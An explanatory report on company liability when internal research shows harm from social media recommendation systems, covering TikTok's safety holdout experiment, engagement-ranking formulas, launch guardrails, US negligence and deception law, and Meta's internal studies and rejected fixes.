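# Company liability when internal research finds a harm and the automated system keeps pursuing it

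## What happens when a company's research and its automated system pull in different directions?

Companies that run social media feeds, advertising systems and similar services employ researchers who study how the product affects its users. They also run automated systems that select what each user sees next. The researchers may find that the product injures some users while the automated system keeps selecting whatever raises the metric its engineers set. Courts then have to decide what the company knew, what it owed its users and whether it misled them. In the United States, these questions have come up mostly in lawsuits over social media and teenagers.

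In 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful content. It kept about 10% of its US users, some 15 million people, on the old version to find out whether the safer feed was less addictive. This account comes from a confidential TikTok review of March 2023, which Bloomberg reported on. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes it. One of the users on the old version was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks. They found that 73% carried themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles without breaking any rule, and that almost 10% did break the rules. The safety change, they wrote, "did not take effect on this user by design". The Law Society of Ireland's *US senators slam TikTok’s ‘depraved’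 experiment* reprints a passage in which they described the choice as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU", or daily active users.

*TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that it runs tests in which some users keep the original version, but denied that the tests make the platform less safe for them. Comparison groups are a reasonable method, since without one it is hard to tell whether a safety change works. But according to Stanciuc, this comparison was meant to measure "stickiness", a figure that investors watch, and it ran for up to a year. The viewing figures do not prove that the old feed caused the boy's death, but they do show that the company had identified a harm, built a remedy and then left the old system running for millions of people while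 it measured how much the remedy reduced use.

### From prediction to score to choice

An optimizer is an automated system that chooses actions so as to raise a measured score. The score is its objective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, sets out the steps for a social media feed. A quick filter first cuts the stock of posts to a few hundred candidates. A statistical model then estimates, from past behavior, how likely this user is to like each candidate, comment on it or share it. Engineers have fixed a weight for each kind of reaction, and the system multiplies and adds:

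score of a post = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The feed shows posts roughly in descending order of score. Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" formula worked this way, but also adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting. YouTube ranks videos by how many minutes it expects the user to watch.

Whatever the user does next becomes data for the next round of predictions. Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, who wrote a primer on these systems for judges in February 2026, stress that a pause or a rewatch counts as interest whether the user was fascinated or upset. (An endowment of the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, paid for the primer, so its legal sections deserve a more sceptical reading than its technical ones, which largely follow Narayanan.)

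Nothing in the formula refers to harm. Narayanan explains that a company may well care about happy users or civic health, but nobody can measure how one post at one moment affects either. Companies do get engagement data on every post, so they use engagement as a stand-in. People chose that measure and can replace it. YouTube, for example, ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and the company then switched to watch time.

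### Three places where a finding can enter

A harm finding is a result from a company's own research indicating that its product injures people. The company can use the finding to change what its optimizer does by adding a term to the score the system optimizes, setting a hard limit on what the system may choose, or creating a test that new versions must pass before launch.

Suppose a company can run any one of three ranking policies. Policy A yields 60 minutes of use a day and harms 8% of users, B yields 58 minutes and harms 5%, and C yields 52 minutes and harms 2%. An optimizer that maximizes minutes selects A. If the company adds a rule that no more than 5% of users may be harmed, A is no longer allowed, and the optimizer selects B because it yields more minutes than C.

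The alternative is to penalize harm in the score, which becomes minutes minus λ times the percentage of users harmed. Here λ (lambda) is the number of minutes the company will give up to spare one percentage point of its users.

| Policy | Minutes | Harmed | Score at λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 8% | **60** | **56** | 52 | 36 |
| B | 58 | 5% | 58 | 55.5 | **53** | 43 |
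| C | 52 | 2% | 52 | 51 | 50 | **46** |

Moving from A to B loses two minutes and avoids three points of harm, or 2/3 of a minute per point. Moving from B to C loses six minutes for another three points, or two minutes per point. The optimizer therefore picks A when λ is below 2/3, B when it is between 2/3 and 2, and C when it is above 2. If a finding stays in a report, λ is zero. In the column for λ = 0.5, the company can truthfully tell a regulator that its ranking score includes a penalty for harm, but the optimizer still picks A, as it would without the penalty.

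Real penalties can have the same threshold. Platforms often demote a suspect post, showing it to fewer people without removing it. In Narayanan's simulation, a 10% cut in the chance that a user sees a post barely changed the post's reach, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold.

Companies do use terms of this kind. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that most platforms give substantial ranking weight to measures of quality and accept some short-term loss of engagement. Its participants generally believed that many of these measures bring users back in the long term. This is practitioners' opinion, but it is plausible, and it suggests that companies adopt penalties more readily when they are eventually profitable. If the people a feed harms keep scrolling, the company has no commercial reason to raise λ above zero.

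The finding is also hard to translate into engineering changes, because "8% of users harmed" describes a whole policy, while a ranking system scores single posts. Before engineers can attach a λ to the finding, they need a way to predict which posts will harm which users. A survey alone does not supply that, so an engineer who answers a research memo with "what would you like me to change?" may be asking a fair question.

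### The launch test

Companies try most changes on a sample of users before releasing them to everyone. A guardrail metric is a measure that must not worsen by more than a set amount during this trial. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) formalizes Spotify's rule for deciding whether to release a change. At least one success metric must clearly improve, a statistical test must show that any decline in each guardrail metric is smaller than the set amount, and no metric may significantly worsen.

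A guardrail protects only the metrics that someone chose to include. In *Neutral Is Not Free*, written for Meta, Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026) discuss technical changes that should not affect users' behavior. They criticize the common practice of calling such a change safe whenever the statistical margin of error includes zero, because with little data it nearly always does. They propose using the expected loss instead, which is the probability that the metric falls multiplied by the average size of the fall if it happens. If a trial's best estimate is no effect, the expected loss is about 0.4% when the standard error is 1%, and about 1.2% when it is 3%. The common practice would call both trials safe. Under the thresholds they fitted to 17 past decisions by Meta's experts, the first would go to review (above 0.3%) and the second would be blocked (above 1%).

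In that paper, "harm" means a fall in a company metric, not injury to users. The same arithmetic would work for injury, and the criticism of the old rule is stronger there. Serious harms are often rare and affect small groups, so trials measure them poorly, and a rule that treats noisy results as precise will miss them.

Even a guardrail on harm can miss existing harm, because it compares a proposed version with the current one. If the company already runs Policy A, harm stays at 8% and the guardrail is never triggered. An engineer who proposes Policy B has to explain a 3.3% drop in minutes, which would fail a 1% guardrail on use. The launch test would then count against switching to the less harmful policy.

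Guardrails can also be overridden. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou in which AI agents propose ranking changes, write the code and run the trials. In three weeks it turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes and raised users' time in the app by 0.561%. The system blocks any change that severely damages a guardrail metric. If the damage is moderate, the change goes to an exception review, which can still approve it if the gain is large enough "to justify the externality". The review also sets a λ, the trade-off between gain and harm, but does so case by case. When agents generate ideas at this rate, anything the objective and guardrails leave out has many more chances to get worse.

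### What the law asks

An injured user in the United States has four main kinds of claim, and each fits the company running Policy A differently.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes injury. Rossini (2026), in *Big tech has defeated everything for 30 years*, explains that a manufacturer's duty covers harms it could reasonably foresee. The manufacturer needs to have foreseen only the general type of harm, not the specific injury or plaintiff. Internal research matters so much as evidence because a company can hardly call a harm unforeseeable when its own staff measured it.

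Product liability concerns the product itself. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, and in many states must point to a reasonable alternative design. Policy B looks like one, though it gives up two minutes. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. Companies contest both claims by citing the First Amendment and Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content.

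Consumer deception claims, which state attorneys general often bring, concern what the company said. A misleading statement that matters to consumers can be enough, and many of the statutes do not require proof of intent to mislead. Plaintiffs often bring design and deception claims together. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* that four states that took Meta to trial in August 2026 allege that it designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children and lied to the public about the risks.

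Fraud is narrower because the plaintiff must show that the victim relied on a false statement and that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, a state of mind called scienter.

States of mind can be roughly ranked by seriousness. The lowest is constructive knowledge, the "should have known" of negligence, under which the law may treat a company as knowing of a harm that a competent company in the same business would have checked for and found. A manager who sees signs of a grave risk and launches anyway is reckless, and one who has read and believed the 8% figure has actual knowledge. Intent, in the ordinary sense of wanting the injury, is rare in these cases, because the engineers wanted more minutes of use. The ranking affects damages as well as blame, because states commonly reserve punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, for conscious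 disregard of others' safety or something worse. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that two US senators wrote to TikTok in August 2026 that it had "knowingly withheld a critical safety measure", an accusation more serious than negligence.

A company acts only through people. It is legally responsible, under the ordinary rule of employer liability, for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if no executive approved them.

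The evidence usually comes from the company's own files. During discovery in American civil cases, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its employees under oath, and a judge can compel a party that refuses. Legal privilege protects requests for legal advice but seldom an ordinary research report. Much of the material stays under seal at first. TikTok's review was under a court seal when Bloomberg described it in August 2026; two months later, New York's attorney general included details of the experiment in the public version of an amended complaint. In that complaint, New York also alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, non-working versions of safety tools they had tried to turn on (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). Evidence can also be shared between cases,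 and Rossini notes that the California state proceeding, which has about 1,600 plaintiffs, has the same pool of evidence as the federal litigation, including internal Meta documents.

### Three teams

Suppose the company that runs Policy A has three teams. The research team has the 8% figure, but it does not set the ranking score and may never have seen the formula. The ranking team knows that the score counts only minutes, but it has not read the research. The communications team has seen neither the research nor the formula. It tells parents that the company puts young users' safety first, and the person who writes that sentence believes it.

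Senior people can be poorly informed too. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in August 2026 that it was "news to me" that employees had limited his exposure to data on teen safety (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*).

Dividing the work among teams is a poor defense to negligence, because a reasonable company would tell the people who set the system's score about a result like that. The statement to parents, if misleading, can also violate a deception statute that doesn't require intent. Fraud is harder to prove. The researchers told the public nothing, the engineers only raised minutes, and the spokesperson was sincere, so no employee committed a fraud for which the company could be liable. The plaintiff would have to persuade a court to combine what the three teams knew and attribute it all to the company, a disputed doctrine that lawyers call collective knowledge.

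## What harms did the companies' own research find, and how strong was the evidence?

Internal research rarely produces a finding of harm as clear as "8% of users harmed". Most of the internal studies now public are surveys in which people reported how a product made them feel, and most come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large number of documents to Congress and the press in 2021, and lawsuits made many more public. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch catalogue 31 Meta studies in After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*.

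School districts suing the platforms in federal court in Oakland quote dozens of these documents in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Their lawyers wrote the brief to win, and picked the quotations from exhibits numbered past 1,100. Some of the most striking lines come from office chat, such as a researcher telling a colleague that Instagram "is a drug". That remark may help to prove what employees thought, but it doesn't measure harm. The studies are better evidence, though they vary a lot.

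### "One in three teen girls"

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal quoted a 2019 Instagram slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The "one in three" was a share of the girls who said they had body image issues, as Meta's head of research explained in a reply to the Journal (Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*). Many readers must have taken it as a share of all the girls on Instagram. The researchers had first asked people whether they struggled with each of 12 issues, and then asked those who did whether Instagram made that issue better, worse or neither. If half of all girls have body image issues, the figure for all girls is about one in six.

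Meta's figures for girls who reported each problem look like this (two of the "worse" figures follow by subtraction):

| Problem | Instagram made it better | No impact | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 32% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

Tech Oversight Project's *Fast Facts Social Media Addiction Trials* (2026), a campaign fact sheet, states that more than 40% of teens said Instagram made them feel unattractive. The figure appears to come from a survey in which 41% of the teens who felt unattractive, not 41% of all teens, said the feeling had started on Instagram.

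Raychoudhury stressed that on 11 of the 12 issues, more girls reported help than harm. That is a good answer to the charge that Instagram is toxic for girls in general, but it is a weak defense against a claim by a girl in the 13%. Instagram helped other girls with suicidal thoughts, and a company doesn't usually escape liability for injuring one customer by showing that it helped another.

The Journal also drew on an October 2019 slide deck about teenagers' mental health. Facebook's researchers had surveyed about 2,600 American and British teenagers and held focus groups with 40 who were having a hard time. According to one slide, 6% of American and 13% of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Before releasing the deck, the company added notes criticizing its own researchers' work. In those notes, Facebook (2019) said the calculation left out teenagers who had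 problems but blamed none of them on Instagram, and that this alone roughly doubled the percentages. The calculation also left out teenagers with no problems. Only 16 respondents, about 1% or less of the sample, had suicidal thoughts that they felt began on Instagram. The survey reached only accounts with a current email address and included nobody who didn't use Instagram. Teenagers who were unhappy with their lives may also have been more likely to blame the app.

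These criticisms are mostly fair, and 16 answers are too few to support a national estimate. But even a rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 teenagers in every million users. The researchers resented the notes. One testified that the company "makes it sound like I was just guessing". Another wrote privately that they understood why Meta had to dispute causation in public, but not why it found it so hard to take responsibility internally for bad experiences it could reduce.

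Meta had published neither deck before the leak. Raychoudhury denied that the company was hiding anything and said its internal slides deliberately highlight the worst results to find things to fix. That is a reasonable way to run research, but it makes leaked slides look worse than the full data. It also means the slides were written for people who could change the product. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy*, a draft discussion paper that Harvard's Shorenstein Center published in 2023, counts 70 distinct recommendations in the leaked youth studies.

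### Users who felt they could not stop

Meta's researchers avoided the word "addiction" and measured "problematic use". They counted people who, very often or all the time, felt guilty or out of control about using Facebook and also said it was damaging their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity.

In 2018, Facebook researchers surveyed 20,000 American users and matched their answers to a month of data on their activity on the site. They classed 3.1% as severe cases of problematic use and 55% as mild ones, and the results went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer. In public, the company gave 3.1% "as an upper bound". A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries put problematic use at 12.5%, and according to the districts, Meta never released it. The second survey used revised questions and covered different countries,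 so the increase doesn't show that the problem quadrupled in a year. But it does show how much the estimate depends on the definition, which makes it hard to defend calling 3.1% an upper bound.

For teenagers, the main study of this kind is Project Myst (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), which began in 2023 and followed 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. The University of Chicago was involved, according to Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction*. In early results, 37% of the teenagers reported using Instagram without really paying attention to their use, and 28% reported trouble controlling it. Neither measure was associated with how closely parents supervised them, according to either the parents or the teenagers. The districts allege that Meta has never disclosed these results.

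The districts' lawyers go further than the data when they conclude that parents are not to blame, as does the Geo News headline that calls parental controls ineffective. Parents tend to tighten the rules when a child is already struggling, so strict supervision and heavy use may go together even if the rules help. A study that only observes families cannot separate this tendency from the effect of the rules. The British government tested restrictions on 13- to 17-year-olds in *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026). In interviews, families described a 9pm to 7am curfew as the most manageable limit to enforce, with the most consistent benefits for sleep. The pilot was small and qualitative, but it is a reason to think parents can do something. Myst does undermine any assumption at Meta that ordinary supervision was already keeping the problem in check.

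Meta also surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians in 2022, and 81% said that social media made patients' anxiety disorders worse. Clinicians see only people who are unwell, so the survey is weak evidence about the average user, but it was a good way to find out whether vulnerable users were at risk.

### Project Mercury

All of these are surveys, which cannot show how the same people would have fared without the product. In late 2019 Meta, with the survey firm Nielsen as a partner, designed a study that might show this. Researchers would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as usual. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the researchers could attribute a later difference in mood to the break. Meta's staff thought the design was "of much higher quality" than the outside research.

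In pilot tests, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that the explanation given inside the company was that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the findings. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked colleagues whether that could really explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it left a bad result unpublished and the result leaked. Meta has said publicly that it stopped because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*, which summarizes a Reuters report.

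Participants knew whether they had quit Facebook, which weakens the evidence. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it and then report feeling better, which researchers call an expectancy effect. The outcomes were all self-reported, and a week is short. The districts do not give the number of participants or the size of the improvement in their description of the pilot, and they do not say that any of the participants were teenagers.

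But the same objection was foreseeable before the pilot, and Meta had ways to test it. Researchers could have asked people beforehand what they expected, then checked whether those who expected nothing improved too. They could also have measured sleep from phone data as well as asking about mood. A month-long trial was already planned, but Meta stopped at the pilot and gave up the chance to follow a worrying result it considered unreliable with a more reliable test.

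A much larger outside experiment had similar results. Wakerell-Cruz, in *6-week Facebook, Instagram break linked to improved mental health*, describes a Stanford study of roughly 36,000 users before the 2020 US election, about 27% of whom were paid to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. People who left Facebook reported better emotional well-being, and the effect for Instagram was weaker. These participants also knew they had quit, so their expectations could still have affected their answers, despite the larger sample.

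In December 2020, three months after the date on the Mercury pilot's slides, Facebook answered "No" to two written questions from the US Senate, which asked whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or of anxiety. The districts call this a lie to Congress. Mercury alone does not prove that, since the pilot was not a study of teenage girls. The answer looks worse given the 2019 deck, in which researchers reported that young people openly blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression. Meta can defend a literal "No" because self-reports are not a measured correlation, but an open answer would have included more detail.

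### Béjar's survey and the official figures

Arturo Béjar, an engineer who had run user protection at Facebook until 2015, returned in 2019 to work with Instagram's well-being team, partly because his 14-year-old daughter had received a sexual message on Instagram. He pushed for a survey of users' experiences, which became the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Slides from Instagram (2024), filed in court that year, show that in June and July 2021 the company asked each user in a random sample about five bad experiences from a list of 22.

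In the survey, 51.6% of respondents had had at least one of the five experiences they were asked about in the previous seven days. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, the figure was 57.3%. The share who had had at least one of the full list of 22 experiences must have been higher. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves that week because of other people's posts. Tsuji (2025), who interviewed Béjar, reports in *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* that 13% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received an unwanted sexual advance that week, and puts the survey at 270,000 responses.

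Meta's published "prevalence" figures were far lower than Béjar's. Prevalence is the share of all views that land on posts breaking the company's rules, while Béjar counted people. Both figures can be correct, because a small share of views can affect a large share of teenagers. If one view in 1,000 lands on such a post and a teenager sees 300 posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Prevalence also leaves out anything that upsets people without breaking a rule. Because it is based on views of posts, it is a poor guide to harm in private messages, where 68.6% of the unwanted advances took place.

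A Meta spokesman replied that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance, according to a news report that afridaynews (2023) reposted. The worldwide sample does limit what an American court can learn from the survey about American children. The complaint about definitions is weaker, because only the recipient can say whether an advance was unwanted. A better objection is that a third of the respondents never reached the question about age, and those who did may differ from those who gave up.

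The survey also contained an experiment. Instagram had kept a "holdout" group of users without its recent well-being changes, and it asked both this group and users with the changes about the problems its teams had worked on in the first half of 2021. Users with the changes reported significantly less disturbing violence, less trouble posting, and more worry about privacy. The groups did not differ significantly on any other problem compared, though the survey was large enough to detect a gap of about one percentage point. This is probably the most rigorous result in the deck, and it suggests that users noticed no effect from most of the safety work done in those six months.

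Béjar emailed his findings to Zuckerberg, Sandberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and the product chief Chris Cox in autumn 2021. He told Tsuji that Zuckerberg never replied, Sandberg sympathized but did not follow up, and Mosseri and Cox said they already knew. He also says that after discussions with the legal and communications departments, he had to present the results internally as a hypothesis. Meta tried to keep him from testifying at the 2026 trial brought by four states, but the judge refused to bar him (Ruwitch 2026, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*). The states rely heavily on Meta's internal studies in that trial. Meta calls their claims unsubstantiated and points to its protections for teenagers.

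### TikTok, Snap and YouTube

The districts spend about 12 pages of their brief on what Meta knew, seven on TikTok, six on Snap and three on YouTube. A shorter section may mean that the product is safer or that the company did less research. For Snap, which runs Snapchat, the districts allege knowledge and also "willful blindness", meaning that the company avoided finding out.

TikTok's March 2023 review is the most informative of the non-Meta documents described so far. The experiment behind it was very large, but it measured how much people used the app, not how they felt. The part about harm was a close study of one boy's feed, done after his death, which provides strong evidence of what the system showed him but weak evidence of how it affected him.

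Google disputes the comparison with Meta, telling LegalReader that YouTube is a streaming service and not a social network. The distinction has some merit. Findings about teenagers comparing themselves with their friends may not apply to a site where people mostly watch strangers' videos, but those about losing track of time might, given YouTube's focus on watch time.

### Does social media cause mental illness?

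Outside researchers disagree, partly because they are answering different questions. NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment* distinguishes between two of them. The first is whether ordinary use is safe for an individual adolescent, and the second is whether smartphones and social media caused the spike in adolescent mental illness that began in the early 2010s. An injured teenager's lawsuit depends on the first question, so it could succeed even if something else caused the national trend.

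Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that social media is unsafe and that the harm is large enough to show up in national figures. They present the research as a mock civil case, with three lines of evidence on direct harms and four on whether social media raises the risk of anxiety and depression and whether cutting back helps.

The pattern of use may matter as much as the hours. Science News' *Screen addiction affects teens’ mental health. How to spot it, and help* describes a study that surveyed over 4,000 young Americans repeatedly between 2015 and 2023. By the end, up to half showed signs of addiction or growing addiction to phones or social media, though some of the increase may only reflect children getting access as they grew older. Following the same children helps show whether compulsive use or distress came first, but it cannot rule out that something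 else, such as trouble at home, caused both.

Sceptics can point to new experiments in which limiting social media use did not improve young adults' well-being. Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* covers an attempt to repeat an influential 2018 study in which undergraduates cut back. In the new trials, researchers generally limited participants to 30 minutes a day for three weeks and checked screenshots of their phone use. A further trial, with 229 people, allowed 60 minutes and sent daily reminders (ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026)). But few participants kept to the limits, so the trials are good evidence that asking young adults to use less achieves little, and much weaker evidence about the effects of actually using less. The participants were also older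 than the children in most of the lawsuits.

Researchers also disagree about how to combine such experiments. In a 2025 commentary listed in The Anxious Generation's *Tech and Society Lab at NYU*, Rausch and Haidt argue that nobody should use a meta-analysis by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson to inform the debate.

These experiments mostly compare averages, so they can miss a large harm to a small group. Suppose social media makes 5% of teenagers worse off by half a standard deviation, a substantial decline, and doesn't affect the rest. The average would change by only 0.025 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb (16 divided by the square of the effect), a trial would need about 25,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. Few universities can recruit 50,000 teenagers, but a large platform can easily run a test that size, so the best evidence on a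 harmed minority would probably have to come from the companies or their data. Comparing averages would also hide a large benefit to a minority.

On the evidence so far, social media probably does serious harm to some adolescents. It is still unclear how many it harms, or how much of the national rise in mental illness it explains. Long trials in which teenagers actually stay off the apps, and which measure outcomes such as diagnoses as well as questionnaire answers, would do more to settle these questions than another survey.

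### Too weak to prove the injury, strong enough to act on

A plaintiff seeking damages for an injury has to show that the product can cause that kind of injury (general causation) and that it did so in this case. None of Meta's surveys could establish that alone, nor could a one-week pilot.

A duty to investigate or disclose can arise much sooner, because it depends on what a careful company would have done with the information it had. If 16 drivers report that their brakes failed, the manufacturer can't calculate a failure rate from those reports, and some of the drivers may be wrong, but it would be careless to stop investigating. This comparison makes the plaintiffs' case look slightly stronger than it is, because an engineer can take a brake apart to check for a fault, while it is harder to check whether an automated system harmed someone.

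Lawyers for the injured users and school districts argue in Gupta Wessler's *Principal and Response Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) that Meta knew for years that its platforms led to compulsive use and chose not to warn. After a hearing in January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to end a Kentucky school district's negligence and public nuisance claims before trial. The court found enough evidence for a jury to consider, but it did not find that the district had proved causation.

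If the Mercury pilot was as flawed as Meta maintains, it proves little about how Facebook affects people, but Meta then had even more reason to run the month-long trial.

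## Why did the findings not change what the systems optimized?

In most of the well-documented cases, employees responded to the research by proposing a change to the system, and often built and tested it. The company then weighed the change against the metric the system already maximized, and usually rejected or weakened it.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula (MSI) began partly as a response to research on harm. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favor interaction with friends and family, because studies suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being. He expected time on the site to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes another motive found in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and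 staff feared that people would eventually leave.

The company measured success in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30, with multipliers based on how the two people were connected. Before multipliers, four significant comments (120 points) outscored 100 likes, even if the comments insulted the author.

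The change worked by Facebook's own measures. In August 2018 tests, time spent fell as predicted, comments declined more slowly and daily use mostly improved. But Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new formula. Parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own choices, but the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

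Part of the problem was easy to fix. According to Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, Facebook had given the same heavy weight to all five of its newer reactions, including "love" and "haha". It later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, after which users saw less misinformation and were no less active, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

Fixing "downstream MSI" was harder. This part of the formula raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing its influence on civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg extending the change to other subjects. She told colleagues that he was open to a test, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a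 material tradeoff with MSI impact."

The researchers blamed the MSI score for the problem. If engineers have already tuned a system to maximize a score, almost any change they make for another reason will lower that score. A rule against any material loss of MSI therefore allows engineers to correct plain mistakes, such as the weight on anger, and to make fixes too small to have much effect, but it blocks any fix that works by making the system optimize less for MSI.

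The trade-off was probably real. In an academic experiment around the 2020 election, removing reshared posts from people's feeds reduced how much they saw from untrustworthy sources, but also reduced their clicks and reactions (Moody College of Communication, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*). Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimization to some extent, and that the company had an integrity team to deal with this. In August 2021, about 16 months after Stepanov's meeting, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said this was because the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects, which is close to what the data scientists had been arguing since 2019.

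### A weaker version of "bad for the world"

In 2020 another Facebook team asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and had the News Feed demote them. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) quotes the team's summary: "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." A session is one opening of the app, and executives closely watched the number of sessions.

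The team then tried a milder penalty on a larger set of posts. More objectionable material stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version. In terms of the earlier three-policy example, the team lowered λ, the weight the system gives to harm, until the effect on users' behavior was acceptable to the company. Roose and his colleagues do not say who approved the change. A Facebook spokesman told them that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

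Politics also blocked some fixes. Facebook had a tool for demoting "hate bait", posts that provoke a flood of hateful comments. Two people familiar with the discussions said policy staff limited the tool to Facebook groups because a wider version would mostly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, disputed this and said the tool could have punished publishers unfairly for their followers' comments.

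Facebook could also change its ranking quickly. Within days of the November 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers, and mainstream outlets became more visible. Some employees wanted to keep the "nicer news feed", but Rosen said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

### The price of hiding like counts

Instagram's researchers found that teenagers compared their like counts with other people's and felt bad about the result. In late 2019 the company was testing Project Daisy, a version that hid like counts on all posts except the user's own. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), Harvard's discussion paper on the project, reproduces the test's commercial results alongside those from Facebook's smaller test in Australia.

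| Change when counts were hidden | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) | −0.23% (± 2.29) |
| Ad impressions | −0.06% (± 0.19) | −0.29% (± 0.27) |
| Ad clicks | −0.92% (± 0.30) | −0.43% (± 0.31) |

Instagram's revenue loss could have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 2%. Facebook's revenue figure is too noisy to show a loss or rule one out.

Accounts of the benefit to teenagers differ widely. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023), which is suing Meta, quotes researchers who found a statistically significant fall in social comparison and called Daisy one of the clearest things the company could do for well-being. But Screenagers reproduces a Wall Street Journal passage quoting a slide shown to Zuckerberg in 2020: "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." Both accounts can be accurate. Hiding likes seems to have reduced social comparison,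 the specific problem it was aimed at, without detectably changing a broad measure of well-being, which depends on much else in a teenager's life. The researchers also sound less certain in the Harvard paper than in the complaint. They first recommended launching on Instagram tentatively, calling it "a judgment call".

That launch was due in March 2020. But Daisy missed commercial targets, including revenue, so the team considered whether to modify the launch or block it. Instagram released Daisy in May 2021 as a setting users had to turn on. According to an internal document from that August, quoted by Massachusetts, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35%, almost 50 times as many, left them hidden when that was the default.

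Meta explained the choice by saying that hidden counts were "beneficial for some, and annoying to others". The 35% figure partly supports this, because it means about two-thirds of users turned the counts back on. Meta's explanation is less convincing as a reason for making the setting opt-in, since the annoyed users had shown they could find the switch.

### A time limit judged by its press coverage

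In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors, which they could easily bypass or disable. The Associated Press article *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that, according to Kentucky's complaint, the executive Zhu Wenjia approved the limit on condition that it had little effect on the company's "core metrics". In TikTok's experiment, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

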